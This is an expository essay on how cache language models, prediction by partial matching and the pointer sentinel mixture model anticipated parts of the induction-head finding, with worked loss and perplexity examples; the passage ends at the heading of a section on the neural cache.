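# Cache language models, pointer sentinel mixtures and LSTM context studies: how much of the induction-head finding they anticipated

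## What copying from context means and what the induction-head finding claims

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Copying from context means raising the probability of words and phrases that the text already contains. This improves prediction because a name or technical term that has occurred once in an article is likely to occur again, often inside the same phrase. Engineers first added copying to language models by hand in the late 1980s, using a component that stored recent words and raised their probability. Neural versions followed in 2016, and in 2018 a group at Stanford measured how much a recurrent network copied without one. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, learn to copy without such a component. They identified the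 parts of the network responsible and named them induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads may account for most of what a transformer gains from having more text to read.

The induction-head finding combines claims about text, methods of prediction, what networks learn in training and how those networks work internally. The question of who first showed that language models repeat phrases from earlier in the text, and how, therefore has no single answer. Separating these claims requires a few basic concepts.

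### Prediction and its score

Suppose the text so far is "mr. calloway said mr." and the model must predict the next word. Most readers would guess "calloway". The example is shortened from a Wall Street Journal passage in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018), a study of recurrent networks. In the original passage, well over a hundred words separate the two mentions of the name.

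A bigram model, which looks only at the preceding word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *N-gram Language Models*), does badly here. Its probabilities come from counts in the training text, and in a newspaper "mr." precedes many surnames. The information that singles out "calloway" has to come from further back in the text.

The usual score for one prediction is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose a model gives "said" a probability of 0.5 after "mr. calloway", and gives the second "calloway" only 0.02. The losses are 0.69 and 3.91 nats, so the average is 2.30 and the perplexity over these two words is e^2.30, or 10. A model that chose evenly among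 ten words each time would have the same perplexity. If copying raises the second probability from 0.02 to 0.5, the average loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

Lower is better for both average loss and perplexity, and each can be calculated from the other. A given difference in average loss always corresponds to the same ratio of perplexities, so reducing loss by 0.4 nats cuts perplexity by about a third, whatever its starting value. The same arithmetic applies to recent models, which predict tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole words. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens.

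### How a network keeps the past available

A recurrent network reads one token at a time. At each step it combines the new token with its hidden state, a vector (a list of numbers) that summarises everything it has read, and this gives the next hidden state. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, write the step as

h_t = Φ(x_t, h_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the hidden state after it, and Φ is a function that the network learns. To make a prediction, the network compares h_t with a learned vector for every word in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a set of gates that control how the state changes from step to step, which helps information survive for longer. LSTMs were the usual choice for language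 modelling in the years just before transformers took over.

The hidden state has a fixed size, however long the text grows. As Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, to predict a person's name two paragraphs after its first mention, the network has to encode the name in its state, keep it there while every later word alters that state, and decode it at the right moment. Some of the information is lost along the way, especially for rare words. Learning to do this is also hard, because the training signal tends to fade as it travels back through the same long chain of steps.

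Attention avoids the bottleneck by keeping a vector for every past position and comparing the present position with all of them. Each position plays three roles, called query, key and value (Vassar College, 2025). The query represents the present position in the comparison, the key represents an earlier position, and the value is what that earlier position passes on. The network scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values.

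In the running example, the present position is the second "mr.". Suppose the scores are 0 for the first "mr.", 3 for "calloway", 0 for "said" and 1 for the present position. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1 and 2.7, and dividing by their total of 24.8 gives weights of 0.04, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.11. The output is therefore mostly the value at "calloway". A model can also skip the values and use the weights directly as probabilities for the words at those positions. This distribution is called a pointer, and here it gives "calloway" a probability of 0.81.

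Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. It stacks layers of attention, and each layer has several attention heads, units with their own learned queries, keys and values. Training, rather than the designer, determines what each head matches on. I chose the scores above so that "calloway" would win, but a real network has to learn to produce them, and "calloway" does not resemble "mr." It is the right word to attend to because of the word before it, and an induction head gets that information from another head in an earlier layer.

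### Mixing a copy with an ordinary prediction

Before transformers, the common way to add copying was to compute two probability distributions and mix them. The ordinary model supplies p_vocab, which covers its whole vocabulary. A copy module, meaning any component that engineers add or build in for the purpose of reproducing tokens from the context, supplies p_copy, which covers only words that have already occurred. The final probability of a word w is

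p(w) = (1 − λ) · p_vocab(w) + λ · p_copy(w)

with λ between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.2, let the ordinary model give "calloway" 0.02 as before, and let the pointer above serve as the copy module with its 0.81. The mixture gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.18, and the loss on that word falls from 3.91 nats to 1.73.

A word that has not yet occurred gets nothing from p_copy and keeps only 80% of its ordinary probability, which adds 0.22 nats to its loss. Copying therefore lowers the average loss only if repeats are common enough and the module puts its weight on the right words. Grave and colleagues chose a single λ by trying values on held-out text, whereas Merity and colleagues trained their network to set the copying share for each word.

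In a standard transformer, all heads contribute to one set of logits, the raw scores that a final softmax turns into probabilities. A head copies a token by raising that token's logit, and there is no separate p_copy to mix in.

### The finding as six claims

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, or of the last few tokens, which they call prefix matching. It also raises the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. Given A B … A, the head makes B more probable. In the running example, A is "mr." and B is "calloway".

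The finding that grew up around this definition divides into six claims:

1. Words seen recently are likely to recur.
2. Finding an earlier match of the present context, and predicting what followed it, works well.
3. A network trained only to predict the next token learns to copy without a copy module.
4. It can do so for arbitrary tokens, even random sequences.
5. Researchers can identify the parts responsible and test them by ablation.
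6. These parts form abruptly in training and account for much of in-context learning.

Counting words shows that recent ones tend to recur. Grave and colleagues give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words on the Wikipedia page about tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, a ratio of roughly 750. But recurrence alone predicts the next word only crudely. In "mr. calloway said mr.", half the words are "mr.", while "calloway" and "said" make up a quarter each. A copy module that only counts would put the most weight on "mr.", the least plausible continuation of the three.

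Matching the context takes word order into account. The procedure finds an earlier "mr." and predicts the word that followed it, "calloway". The match can also cover several words, or compare hidden states and accept ones that are similar but not identical. The prediction will be wrong whenever the text departs from an earlier pattern. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice and then, for the first time, "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting that "Potter" during the part of training when induction heads formed. So "works well" has to mean that predictions improve on average over a large amount of text.

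The first two claims could hold even if an engineer had built in all the copying. The third is about what a network learns without a component designed for copying. Attention heads are a slightly awkward case because they can fetch information from any earlier position, which must make copying far easier to learn than it is for an LSTM. I do not count them as copy modules, because they are general-purpose parts that trained networks also use in many other ways. A sceptic could fairly reply that they already provide most of what copying requires.

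A network might give "calloway" a high probability without copying it from the context, because articles about pizza chains in its training text often quoted a Mr. Calloway. To test for copying, Khandelwal and colleagues deleted or replaced the earlier occurrences of a word and measured how much the loss rose.

Random sequences rule out that alternative more thoroughly, so the claim about arbitrary tokens is listed separately. A network could learn to repeat surnames after "mr." and be unable to repeat anything else. Olsson and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 65,536 (2^16) tokens. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from that vocabulary, no predictor can average a loss below ln 65,536, about 11.1 nats, on the first pass. When the sequence repeats, a perfect copier's loss drops to nearly zero, and knowledge of English can't explain the drop. Olsson and colleagues chose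 random tokens because, on natural text, a head might merely attend to earlier words that would fit well in the next position.

Verbatim repetition is a narrow skill. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads and describes them as working together when a model copies meaningful text.

Ablation means removing or altering something to measure what depended on it, whether that is part of the input or part of the network. Deleting the first "calloway" from the input tests whether the prediction relied on that word, but not how the network used it. Olsson and colleagues left the input unchanged and set the contribution of one attention head at a time to zero, which tests a part of the network. The fifth claim is about the network's parts, so only ablating the network can support it.

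In the last claim, "in-context learning" means the fall in loss from early to late positions in a text. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measure the fall by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. In their models with more than one layer, the gap was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. This means that perplexity at the 500th token was at first no more than 14% lower than at the 50th, and later about 33% lower. They describe the change as "previously unknown" on the index page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the Anthropic group publishes this work.

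Induction heads could appear suddenly and still contribute little to in-context learning, so the timing of their appearance doesn't establish how much they contribute. The group rated its own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only transformers, but only medium and correlational for large models.

### What it takes to anticipate a claim

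Earlier work can anticipate one of these claims without bearing on another. If adding a module that looks up earlier matches lowers perplexity, that shows matching is a good way to predict. It doesn't show that a network would learn to match on its own, because an engineer designed the module. Similarly, deleting words from an LSTM's input may give good evidence that the LSTM copies without such a module, but it doesn't show which units do the copying or when in training they formed.

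Evidence for the fourth claim is also evidence for the third, because a network that repeats random sequences with no copy module has learned to copy. A network that repeats only familiar names is evidence for the third claim alone. Complaints that the induction-head papers left out earlier work should also distinguish between these claims, since a paper on caches and a paper on what LSTMs learn would deserve credit for different things.

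## Count-based caches in speech recognition

A speech recogniser often hears a sound that fits several words equally well. In the systems of the 1980s, an acoustic component scored each candidate word by how well it matched the sound, a language model scored it by how likely it was to come next, and the recogniser multiplied the two scores. The language model was often a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from a training text. These counts did not change as the user dictated.

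Roland Kuhn, then a master's student at McGill University, thought the main limitation of trigram models was that they ignore everything before the last two words. *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, 1988) gives the example of a recogniser that has just identified the words "the old". In the training text, "man" followed them 10% of the time and "band" 1%. If the sound fits both words, the trigram model picks "man", even when the last few sentences mentioned a band and no man.

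### The first caches

Kuhn's remedy was to keep a buffer of recent words and raise their probability. He called the buffer a cache, after the small, fast memory where a computer keeps recently used data. In the simplest version, a word's cache probability is its share of the words in the buffer. The usual mixture gives this probability, p_copy, weight λ and combines it with the ordinary prediction, p_static, from a fixed model trained in advance.

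Kuhn's own model first predicted the part of speech of the next word from the two parts of speech before it, then predicted a word within that part of speech. Each common part of speech had its own cache of up to 200 words and its own λ. Kuhn's preliminary conference paper, *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, reported trials on two parts of speech. With λ at 0.2, the cache multiplied the probability of the correct word by an average of 2.3 for singular common nouns and 5.1 for prepositions. In the thesis, Kuhn tested the full model on the LOB corpus, a collection of British prose from 1961. On about 230,000 words of test text, the cache cut perplexity from 332 to 107.

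Later researchers reported far smaller gains, and Kuhn's own numbers give some reason to doubt the gains he reported. He had expected caches to help most with nouns and verbs, which come in bursts as topics change, but the best λ was 0.999 for singular articles such as "a" and "an" and only 0.40 for singular common nouns. Kuhn suggested that 200 words are enough to estimate frequencies well when a category has few members. But a large training text also gives good estimates of those frequencies, so it is unclear what the cache added.

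The figure for prepositions, an average factor of 5.1, is even harder to explain. "Of" makes up roughly a quarter of the prepositions in English prose. Even if the cache contained only "of", a λ of 0.2 would raise the word's probability among prepositions from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.4, a factor of 1.6. The static model may have been giving prepositions too little probability to begin with. Kuhn and his supervisor published a journal article on the model, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition* (Kuhn and de Mori, 1990), and two years later a two-page notice of *Corrections* (Kuhn and de Mori, 1992). The thesis figures predate that notice and are best treated as provisional.

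*Probabilistic Models of Short and Long Distance Word Dependencies in Running Text*, published in 1989 by Kupiec at Xerox, describes a different design. His bigram model kept two sets of counts, one for words in the cache at the time and one for words not in it. He trained and tested it on 1.18 million words of e-mail about the design of the programming language Common Lisp. For each position in the test text, he ranked the vocabulary by score and recorded the correct word's rank. The average rank was between 520 and 670 without the cache, depending on the run, and 7% to 17% lower with it.

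Ranks can't be converted into perplexity, and Kupiec himself warned that e-mail was not the ideal material. Contrary to Kuhn, he also found that function words such as "the" and "of" gained nothing. Kupiec mentions a 1973 system that favoured repeated words before either of them did, giving higher scores to content words once someone had used them.

### How strongly words repeat

A cache can help only if words cluster, and how strongly they cluster can be measured without building a language model. Church did this in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), using several years of Associated Press news stories. He cut each story in half and counted how often a word from the first half occurred again in the second.

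In the 1990 stories, the word "hostages" appeared in both halves of 638 stories, in only the first half of 505, in only the second half of 557, and in neither half of 76,787. It appeared in the second half of about 1.5% of all stories, but in the second half of 56% (638 of 1,143) of the stories that had used it in the first half.

Church's best-known example is Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian leader. The probability p that a story mentioned him was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, a story would mention him twice with probability p², or 0.000036. Church's estimate from the data was 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is 125 times as high.

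Words differ in how much one occurrence raises the chance of another. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 stories, but an occurrence in the first half of a story raised the chance of one in the second half about 22-fold for "Kennedy" and threefold for "except". Distinctive surnames repeated much more than first names like "John". A word's overall frequency had almost no effect on its chance of a second mention. Church thought a simple mixture of a cache and a static model would not easily reproduce this. His results agree with Kupiec's on function words and make Kuhn's weights more surprising.

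Church's counts are also better evidence of clustering than the frequencies of "tiger" that Grave and colleagues quote. The article on tigers is an extreme case because its subject guarantees that the word will recur, whereas Church counted across whole years of news on every subject.

Words also make related words more likely. In the 1990s, Ronald Rosenfeld built this into a language model with trigger pairs, in which one word raises the probability of another. The word "school", for example, makes both "teacher" and another "school" more probable. Goodman (2001) reports in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* that Rosenfeld's triggers cut perplexity by about 25%, but by only about 7% to 15% when the model already had a cache. A good part of the triggers' benefit therefore came from predicting repeated words.

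How recently a word occurred can matter as well as how often. In 1997 Clarkson and Robinson made the cached probability of a word decay exponentially with time, and perplexity fell by 14% on test text from several domains.

### Caches that match the preceding word

All the caches so far raise a word's probability regardless of what comes just before it. In the running example, "mr. calloway said mr.", a unigram cache holds four words and gives "calloway" a probability of 1/4. With a cache weight of λ = 0.2 and a static probability of 0.02, the mixture gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.066. The loss on "calloway" falls from 3.91 nats to 2.72.

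A bigram cache counts pairs instead. If v is the latest word, then

p_cache(w | v) = (times w followed v in the recent text) / (times any word followed v in the recent text)

Only one "mr." in the recent text has a word after it, "calloway", so the cache gives "calloway" a probability of 1. The mixture probability rises to 0.216 and the loss falls to 1.53 nats.

This is already the rule by which Olsson and colleagues define an induction head: given A B … A, predict B. The cache finds earlier occurrences of the current word (prefix matching) and gives probability to the words that followed them (copying). It also makes the same mistakes, and would give "Potter" no probability at the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage.

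The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or whether they are words. Suppose a random sequence from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens is repeated, and no token occurs twice within the sequence. On the second pass, the bigram cache identifies every next token correctly. With λ fixed at 0.2, the model gives that token a probability of just over 0.2, so its loss drops from 11.1 nats to about 1.6. A larger λ would lower the loss further, but on ordinary text it would raise the loss more whenever the cache was wrong. Grave and colleagues point out that a cache can even predict a word missing from the model's original vocabulary, once that word has occurred.

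A bigram cache cannot match contexts that are similar but not identical. If the article's next mention is "chairman calloway", the earlier "mr. calloway" does not help predict "calloway", because "chairman" and "mr." are different entries in the table of counts. The neural cache of 2016 loosened the requirement for an exact match by comparing hidden states.

Kuhn had proposed a cache of this kind at the end of his thesis. It would store trigrams from the dictated text, he suggested, noting that the same noun phrases recur throughout a newspaper story. Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues at IBM built one in 1991 and described it in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*. They used up to 1,000 recent words to compute frequencies for single words, for words given the previous word, and for words given the previous two. They blended these into one cache distribution and mixed it with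 a static trigram model.

The blend is necessary because longer matches are more reliable but rarer. In the running example, the last two words are "said mr.", which haven't occurred together before, so a pure trigram cache would have no counts for predicting the next word.

The group's hardest test set was seven documents, about 4,000 words in total, that staff at an insurance company had dictated. The static model had a perplexity of 262. A unigram cache reduced it to 230, and the cache that also matched preceding words reduced it to 202. The unigram cache lowered average loss by 0.13 nats per word and the matching cache by 0.26, so matching doubled the benefit. Different hand-picked blending weights reduced perplexity to 190. On two larger test sets, where the static model already did well, the full cache cut perplexity from 91 to 75 and from 53 to 49.

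Four thousand words is a small sample, but ten years later Goodman, at Microsoft Research, found much the same ratio with a stronger static model and far more training data. He trained on between 100,000 and 284 million words of business news. By then the idea had reached handbooks such as EAGLES (1997), a European guide to spoken-language systems, which describes the bigram cache and says that researchers had used it successfully.

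Goodman also tried making the use of the cache depend on the context. In his conditional version, the model consulted the trigram cache only if the previous word had already occurred in the document:

p(w) = (a · p_static + b · p_unigram cache + c · p_trigram cache) / (a + b + c)

If the previous word was new, the model dropped the c terms and divided by a + b. It therefore gave copying a larger share of the probability when the previous word had appeared before. Jelinek and colleagues had tried varying the cache weight more finely, choosing from about 50 weights according to the current word, and found this no better than using a single λ.

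In Goodman's tests, caches that used preceding words gave almost twice the improvement of a unigram cache, and it made little difference which version he used. The gain reached 0.6 bits per word with the smallest training set, lowering perplexity by about 34%. With the largest, 284 million words of business news, looking back at the current article still gained as much as 0.23 bits, or about 15%. A cache evidently gives a poorly trained model some knowledge that more training text would have supplied.

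### Fewer recognition errors, sometimes

Speech engineers cared about perplexity mainly because they hoped lowering it would reduce the number of misheard words. Jelinek and colleagues added their cache to TANGORA, IBM's 20,000-word dictation system, and tested it on 14 documents from five speakers. Errors fell by 10% on average. The reduction was about 6% in the first hundred words of a document, when the cache held few words, and nearly 24% after five hundred. The matching cache reduced errors only very slightly more than the unigram cache did, despite its clear lead in perplexity.

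Goodman got no reduction in errors, probably because he filled his cache with the recogniser's own output. IBM's speakers corrected the transcript as they went along, so the cache contained what they had actually said. In Goodman's example, if the system mistakes "recognize speech" for "wreck a nice beach", the cache makes "beach" more likely the next time the user says "speech".

That is a serious problem for a dictation product, but it matters little for copying in later language models, which researchers usually score on text known to be correct. The relevant results there are for perplexity, and they consistently favor matching over counting alone.

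### The same rule in data compression

Predicting text by matching is older than any of these caches. In 1984 John Cleary and Ian Witten published a compression method called prediction by partial matching. Better predictions make the compressed file smaller because an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol with predicted probability p.

The method reads a file one symbol at a time, typically a character. It counts which characters followed earlier occurrences of the last few characters and turns those counts into probabilities. If the next character has never followed that string, the method signals an escape and tries a shorter string. In "mr. calloway said mr. ", the last four characters are "mr. ", including the space, and "c" followed their first occurrence. After "c" arrives, the last four are "r. c", which "a" followed earlier, and the match continues through the rest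 of the name.

Prediction by partial matching needs no training text. The decompressor can rebuild the same counts from what it has already decoded, so the whole predictor is in effect a cache, with no static model beside it. Speech researchers gave their caches a smaller role, using them to correct a model already trained on English text. Finding an earlier match and predicting what followed it was an established technique before anyone trained a neural network that could have learned it.

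In all these systems people wrote the rule, and the data determined only the counts and, in most cases, the weights. On the insurance documents, for instance, Jelinek and colleagues' fitting procedure gave the cache a λ of 0.07. Because λ could have been zero, the positive value is evidence that words repeat often enough in real text for the cache to improve prediction overall, despite taking probability from other words, but it isn't evidence of what a network would learn without the rule.

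## The pointer sentinel mixture model

In September 2016 Merity and colleagues at MetaMind, a Salesforce company, published a model that learns its own way of matching, unlike the older caches. It is an LSTM with a pointer attached. Like a cache, the pointer can only reproduce recent words, in this case the last 100, but training determines which of them get the most probability in a given context. The design builds on pointer networks (Vinyals and colleagues, 2015), which select their output from their inputs, and on the pointer softmax (Gülçehre and colleagues, 2016), which switches between a pointer and an ordinary vocabulary.

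### Why pointing is easier than remembering

Even when an LSTM's hidden state preserves a rare name, the network has difficulty predicting that name from it. To predict "rosenthal", the network must produce a state close to its learned output vector for the name. Most researchers then tested language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Its training part contains "rosenthal" three times, which gives the network very few examples for learning the vector.

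Ordinary attention helps to preserve the name but doesn't solve this problem, because the network still has to decode the weighted sum of vectors. Merity and colleagues give the example of a network that attends equally to "January" and "March". The blended vector may be closest to "February", a month that the text never mentioned. A pointer would assign "February" no probability. To copy a surname with a pointer, the network only has to recognise that a position holds the right sort of word, even if it has almost no information about the surname itself.

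### Scoring the last 100 words

Write h_1, …, h_L for the LSTM's hidden states after each of the last L words, where h_L is the latest. The simplest way to score an earlier position would be to take the dot product of its state with h_L. But the latest word has to be a candidate too, since it may be repeated, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. The latest word would therefore have a large built-in advantage. To avoid this, the model first computes a separate query,

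q = tanh(W h_L + b)

where training sets the matrix W and the vector b, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The score of position i is then q · h_i.

Each h_i here represents the word the LSTM has just read, whereas the neural cache of Grave and colleagues pairs h_i with the word that came next. In the running example, "mr. calloway said mr.", the pointer must find "calloway" using the state the LSTM reached after reading "calloway". Because a recurrent network carries information forward, that state can also reflect the "mr." just before. W could therefore learn to produce, after "mr.", a query that matches words preceded by "mr.". It could equally learn to produce one that matches any surname or any recent noun, and nothing in the design favours the first option.

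A softmax turns the scores into weights a_i, and a word that occurs more than once gets the sum of the weights at all its positions. Suppose an article contains "President Obama discussed the economy" and later "President Obama then flew to Prague". If the next word is "Obama", the model does equally well by pointing to either occurrence or by dividing its weight between them. So nobody has to label the right occurrence, but training also doesn't specifically reward finding the one whose context matches.

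### The sentinel

To let the model predict words that are missing from the window, Merity and colleagues add one more entry to the softmax, a learned vector s called the sentinel, with score q · s. Its share of the probability, g, goes to the LSTM's ordinary prediction:

p(w) = g · p_vocab(w) + (sum of a_i over positions i where w occurs)

In terms of the general mixture, λ is 1 − g, and it changes with every word.

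If the four words of the running example have scores of 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the sentinel has a score of 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39, 1, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.1. The sentinel's share g is about 0.21, and "calloway" receives about 0.56 from the pointer. The two occurrences of "mr." receive 0.15 in total. If the LSTM gives "calloway" 0.02 as before, its final probability is 0.21 × 0.02 + 0.56, or about 0.57. The loss is 0.57 nats, compared with 3.91 without copying and 1.53 with the bigram cache at a fixed λ of 0.2.

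With the same scores, a word that has not yet occurred would keep only 21% of its ordinary probability, adding 1.57 nats to its loss. A cache with λ fixed at 0.79 would therefore do badly on ordinary text. The pointer sentinel network can instead raise the sentinel's score when copying is unlikely to help. With a sentinel score of 5 instead of 1, g would be 0.93 and a new word would lose only 0.07 nats.

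The network could instead have computed g from the hidden state alone, much as the pointer softmax does with its switch. Merity and colleagues argue that the hidden state would then have to track which words are still in the window, and that a vector of fixed size can't do this for hundreds of words. The sentinel makes this tracking unnecessary because its score competes with the scores of the words in the window. The argument is plausible, but they report no run with a different gate. In their preprint, they call this competition crucial to their best model, but they left that remark out of the 2017 conference version. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) use a similar mixture but let the vocabulary prediction set the main gate.

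### Training through the whole window

Training minimises −log p(y), where y is the word that actually came next. For the pointer's part, the paper also gives the loss

−log(g + sum of a_i over positions i where y occurs)

In the example, this loss is −log(0.21 + 0.56), or 0.26 nats. Moving probability from the pointer to the sentinel never increases the loss, which is zero when g is 1. The loss therefore discourages copying the wrong word but doesn't encourage copying.

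That reason comes from the loss, −log p(y). Its slope with respect to the sentinel's score is g · (1 − p_vocab(y)/p(y)), which is positive whenever the LSTM alone gave the correct word less probability than the mixture did. In the example the slope is about 0.20, so a training step lowers the sentinel's score and raises that of "calloway". When the LSTM alone gave the correct word more probability, the slope is negative and training raises the sentinel's score. The network therefore learns when to copy and which word to copy just by being trained to predict the next word.

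The pointer also affects how the LSTM has to be trained. Backpropagation works out how each earlier step contributed to an error, and researchers usually cut it off after a fixed number of steps, often 35. They commonly split the text into blocks of that length, so the error on a block's first word reaches no earlier words. Merity and colleagues went back 100 steps for every predicted word, then moved forward by one word. They also recomputed all the states in the window after each update, because the weights that produced the old states had changed. This is slow, since the LSTM processes 100 words for each prediction it learns from, but it lets the error on a copied name reach the state at the name's earlier mention and make that state easier to find.

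### WikiText and the results

The Penn Treebank is a poor test of copying. Its standard version has 929,000 training words, all in lower case and without punctuation, and every number appears as "N". Its vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words. A marker for unknown words replaces the rest, which make up 4.8% of the text and include many of the rare names that a pointer should help predict. The larger One Billion Word Benchmark has its sentences in random order, so a model can't learn to use context from earlier sentences.

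Merity and colleagues therefore assembled a new dataset, WikiText, from whole Wikipedia articles that editors had rated Good or Featured. It keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and comes in two sizes with the same 60 validation and 60 test articles:

| | Training articles | Training tokens | Vocabulary | Unknown words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiText-2 | 600 | 2.1 million | 33,278 | 2.6% |
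| WikiText-103 | 28,475 | 103 million | 267,735 | 0.4% |

Articles like these repeat themselves a lot. Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* prints the opening paragraphs of the article on the gold dollar as a sample. In them, "dollar" follows lower-case "gold" seven times, while "one" and "rush" each follow it once.

The main comparison is between the pointer model and an LSTM of the same size, with two layers of 650 units. Both used the same regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training text too closely) and the same 100 steps of backpropagation. The pointer added about 424,000 parameters to roughly 20 million. It reduced perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9 on the Penn Treebank's test text, or 0.13 nats per word, and from 100.9 to 80.8 on WikiText-2, or 0.22 nats. The Penn Treebank result was the best yet reported for a single model,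 slightly better than the 71.3 of a network with 32 million parameters. "Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models" gives no results for WikiText-103.

Merity and colleagues sorted the Penn Treebank's words by frequency into ten groups of equal size and found that the gain was larger for rarer words. They also found a gain for frequent words, and suggested that the pointer may select these words directly or that its training signal may have improved the LSTM. The two effects can't be separated in this experiment, because the pointer and LSTM were trained together and the comparison LSTM was a separate network. Switching off the pointer in the trained model would have tested its contribution more directly.

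Perplexity also doesn't show how much of the gain required learned matching. The paper's results table includes a much simpler model from 2012, a five-gram model whose perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 141.2 to 125.7 when a cache was added. That is a gain of 0.12 nats, nearly the same as the pointer's. A stronger model is harder to improve, so the pointer probably helped the LSTM more than that cache would have, but the paper doesn't include a run with the cache on the same LSTM.

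Less than a year later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reported perplexities of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with a larger, better-regularised LSTM and no pointer. The 2016 results therefore don't show how well an LSTM can do without a copy module. Copying still helped the better network, as adding a neural cache lowered its perplexities to 52.8 and 52.0, gains of 0.08 and 0.24 nats.

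### Where the pointer looked

The pointer's weights are also its predictions, so we can see from them which words it would copy. Merity and colleagues print eight examples from the Penn Treebank's validation text. The last column of the table below records whether the word just before the prediction also occurs earlier in the window, directly before a word the pointer favoured.

| Text before the prediction | Next word | g | Words the pointer favoured | Same preceding word? |
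|---|---|---:|---|---|
| "especially for those" | retailers | 0.81 | retailers, investments, chains, institutions | no |
| "projected that overall u.s." | mortality | 0.59 | mortality, rates | no |
| "unhappy with it he" | said | 0.55 | said | no |
| "had to pump in $ N" | billion | 0.44 | billion | yes |
| "dressed like gen." | noriega | 0.12 | douglas | yes |
| "visiting us mr." | iverson | 0.03 | iverson | no |
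| "profitability and sales mr." | rosenthal | 0.00 | rosenthal | no |
| "stock exchange yesterday" | integrated | 0.00 | integrated, the unknown-word marker | no |

Only two of the eight examples fit the strict rule A B … A → B. In the "billion" example, "$ N" appears twice earlier in the window, followed by "billion" both times, and Merity and colleagues note how similar the contexts are. A trigram cache would have made the same prediction. But the nearer "billion" is only about a dozen words back, so a preference for recent words of the right kind would also explain the choice. That preference would also explain their observation that the pointer often supplies units of measurement in phrases such as "increased from N tons to N tons".

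The "gen." example is better evidence of prefix matching. The pointer picked "douglas" from a mention of General Douglas MacArthur 97 words back, almost at the edge of the window. The correct word was "noriega", which wasn't in the window. With g at 0.12, "noriega" could get at most 12% of the total probability, so the loss was at least 2.1 nats. A bigram cache would have favoured the same wrong word. Recency can't explain a choice so far back. A learned preference for surnames after titles doesn't fit perfectly either, since "douglas" is a first name here and is followed by the unknown-word marker in place of "MacArthur". But the network may have treated "douglas" as a surname, which it often is.

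In the "rosenthal" example, the pointer selected only the surname from "bruce rosenthal", 65 words back. The window contains no earlier "mr.", so a bigram cache would have found no match. "Iverson" is a similar case. Its first mention, 45 words back, follows "kenneth", and its second follows "mr." Salesforce's *Teaching Neural Networks to Point to Improve Language Modeling and Translation* explains the model with a similar invented sentence, in which the model must continue "Ms." after an earlier mention of "Janet Yellen". According to the article, the network identifies "Janet" as a first name and predicts that a surname is due.

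This is looser and in some ways more useful than matching exact words. It also depends on what the network has learned about English names and titles, so there is little reason to expect that the pointer could repeat a sequence of random tokens. Merity and colleagues didn't test that, and they didn't change the word before an earlier mention, for instance by replacing the "gen." before "douglas", to see whether the pointer's weight would move. Without such a test, we can't tell from the examples whether the pointer was matching the preceding words, following the topic or favouring recent names. There are only eight examples, chosen mainly from predictions where the model relied on the pointer, so they are weak evidence of how often it behaved in any of these ways.

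The network learned where to point during training, and at least sometimes the result looks like prefix matching. But a built-in copy module reproduced the word at that position, so the network didn't have to learn to copy. For the history of induction heads, it matters whether a network with attention but no pointer would have learned to copy as well.

Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) give some reason for doubt in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*. They added ordinary attention to LSTMs and trained them on 7,500 Wikipedia articles, chosen because they were likely to refer back to people and places already mentioned. Their best version reduced perplexity from 85.2 to 75.8, but it attended mainly to the last five positions. Widening its window from 1 position to 15 only improved perplexity from 76.1 to 75.8. A simpler model with no attention, which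 combined the LSTM's last three outputs, reached 75.9. These results are not directly comparable with the pointer's, because the networks had windows of at most 15 words and backpropagation covered only 20 steps. That gave them little opportunity to learn to fetch a name from 65 words back, though they also made little use of the 15 words available.

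## The neural cache of Grave, Joulin and Usunier

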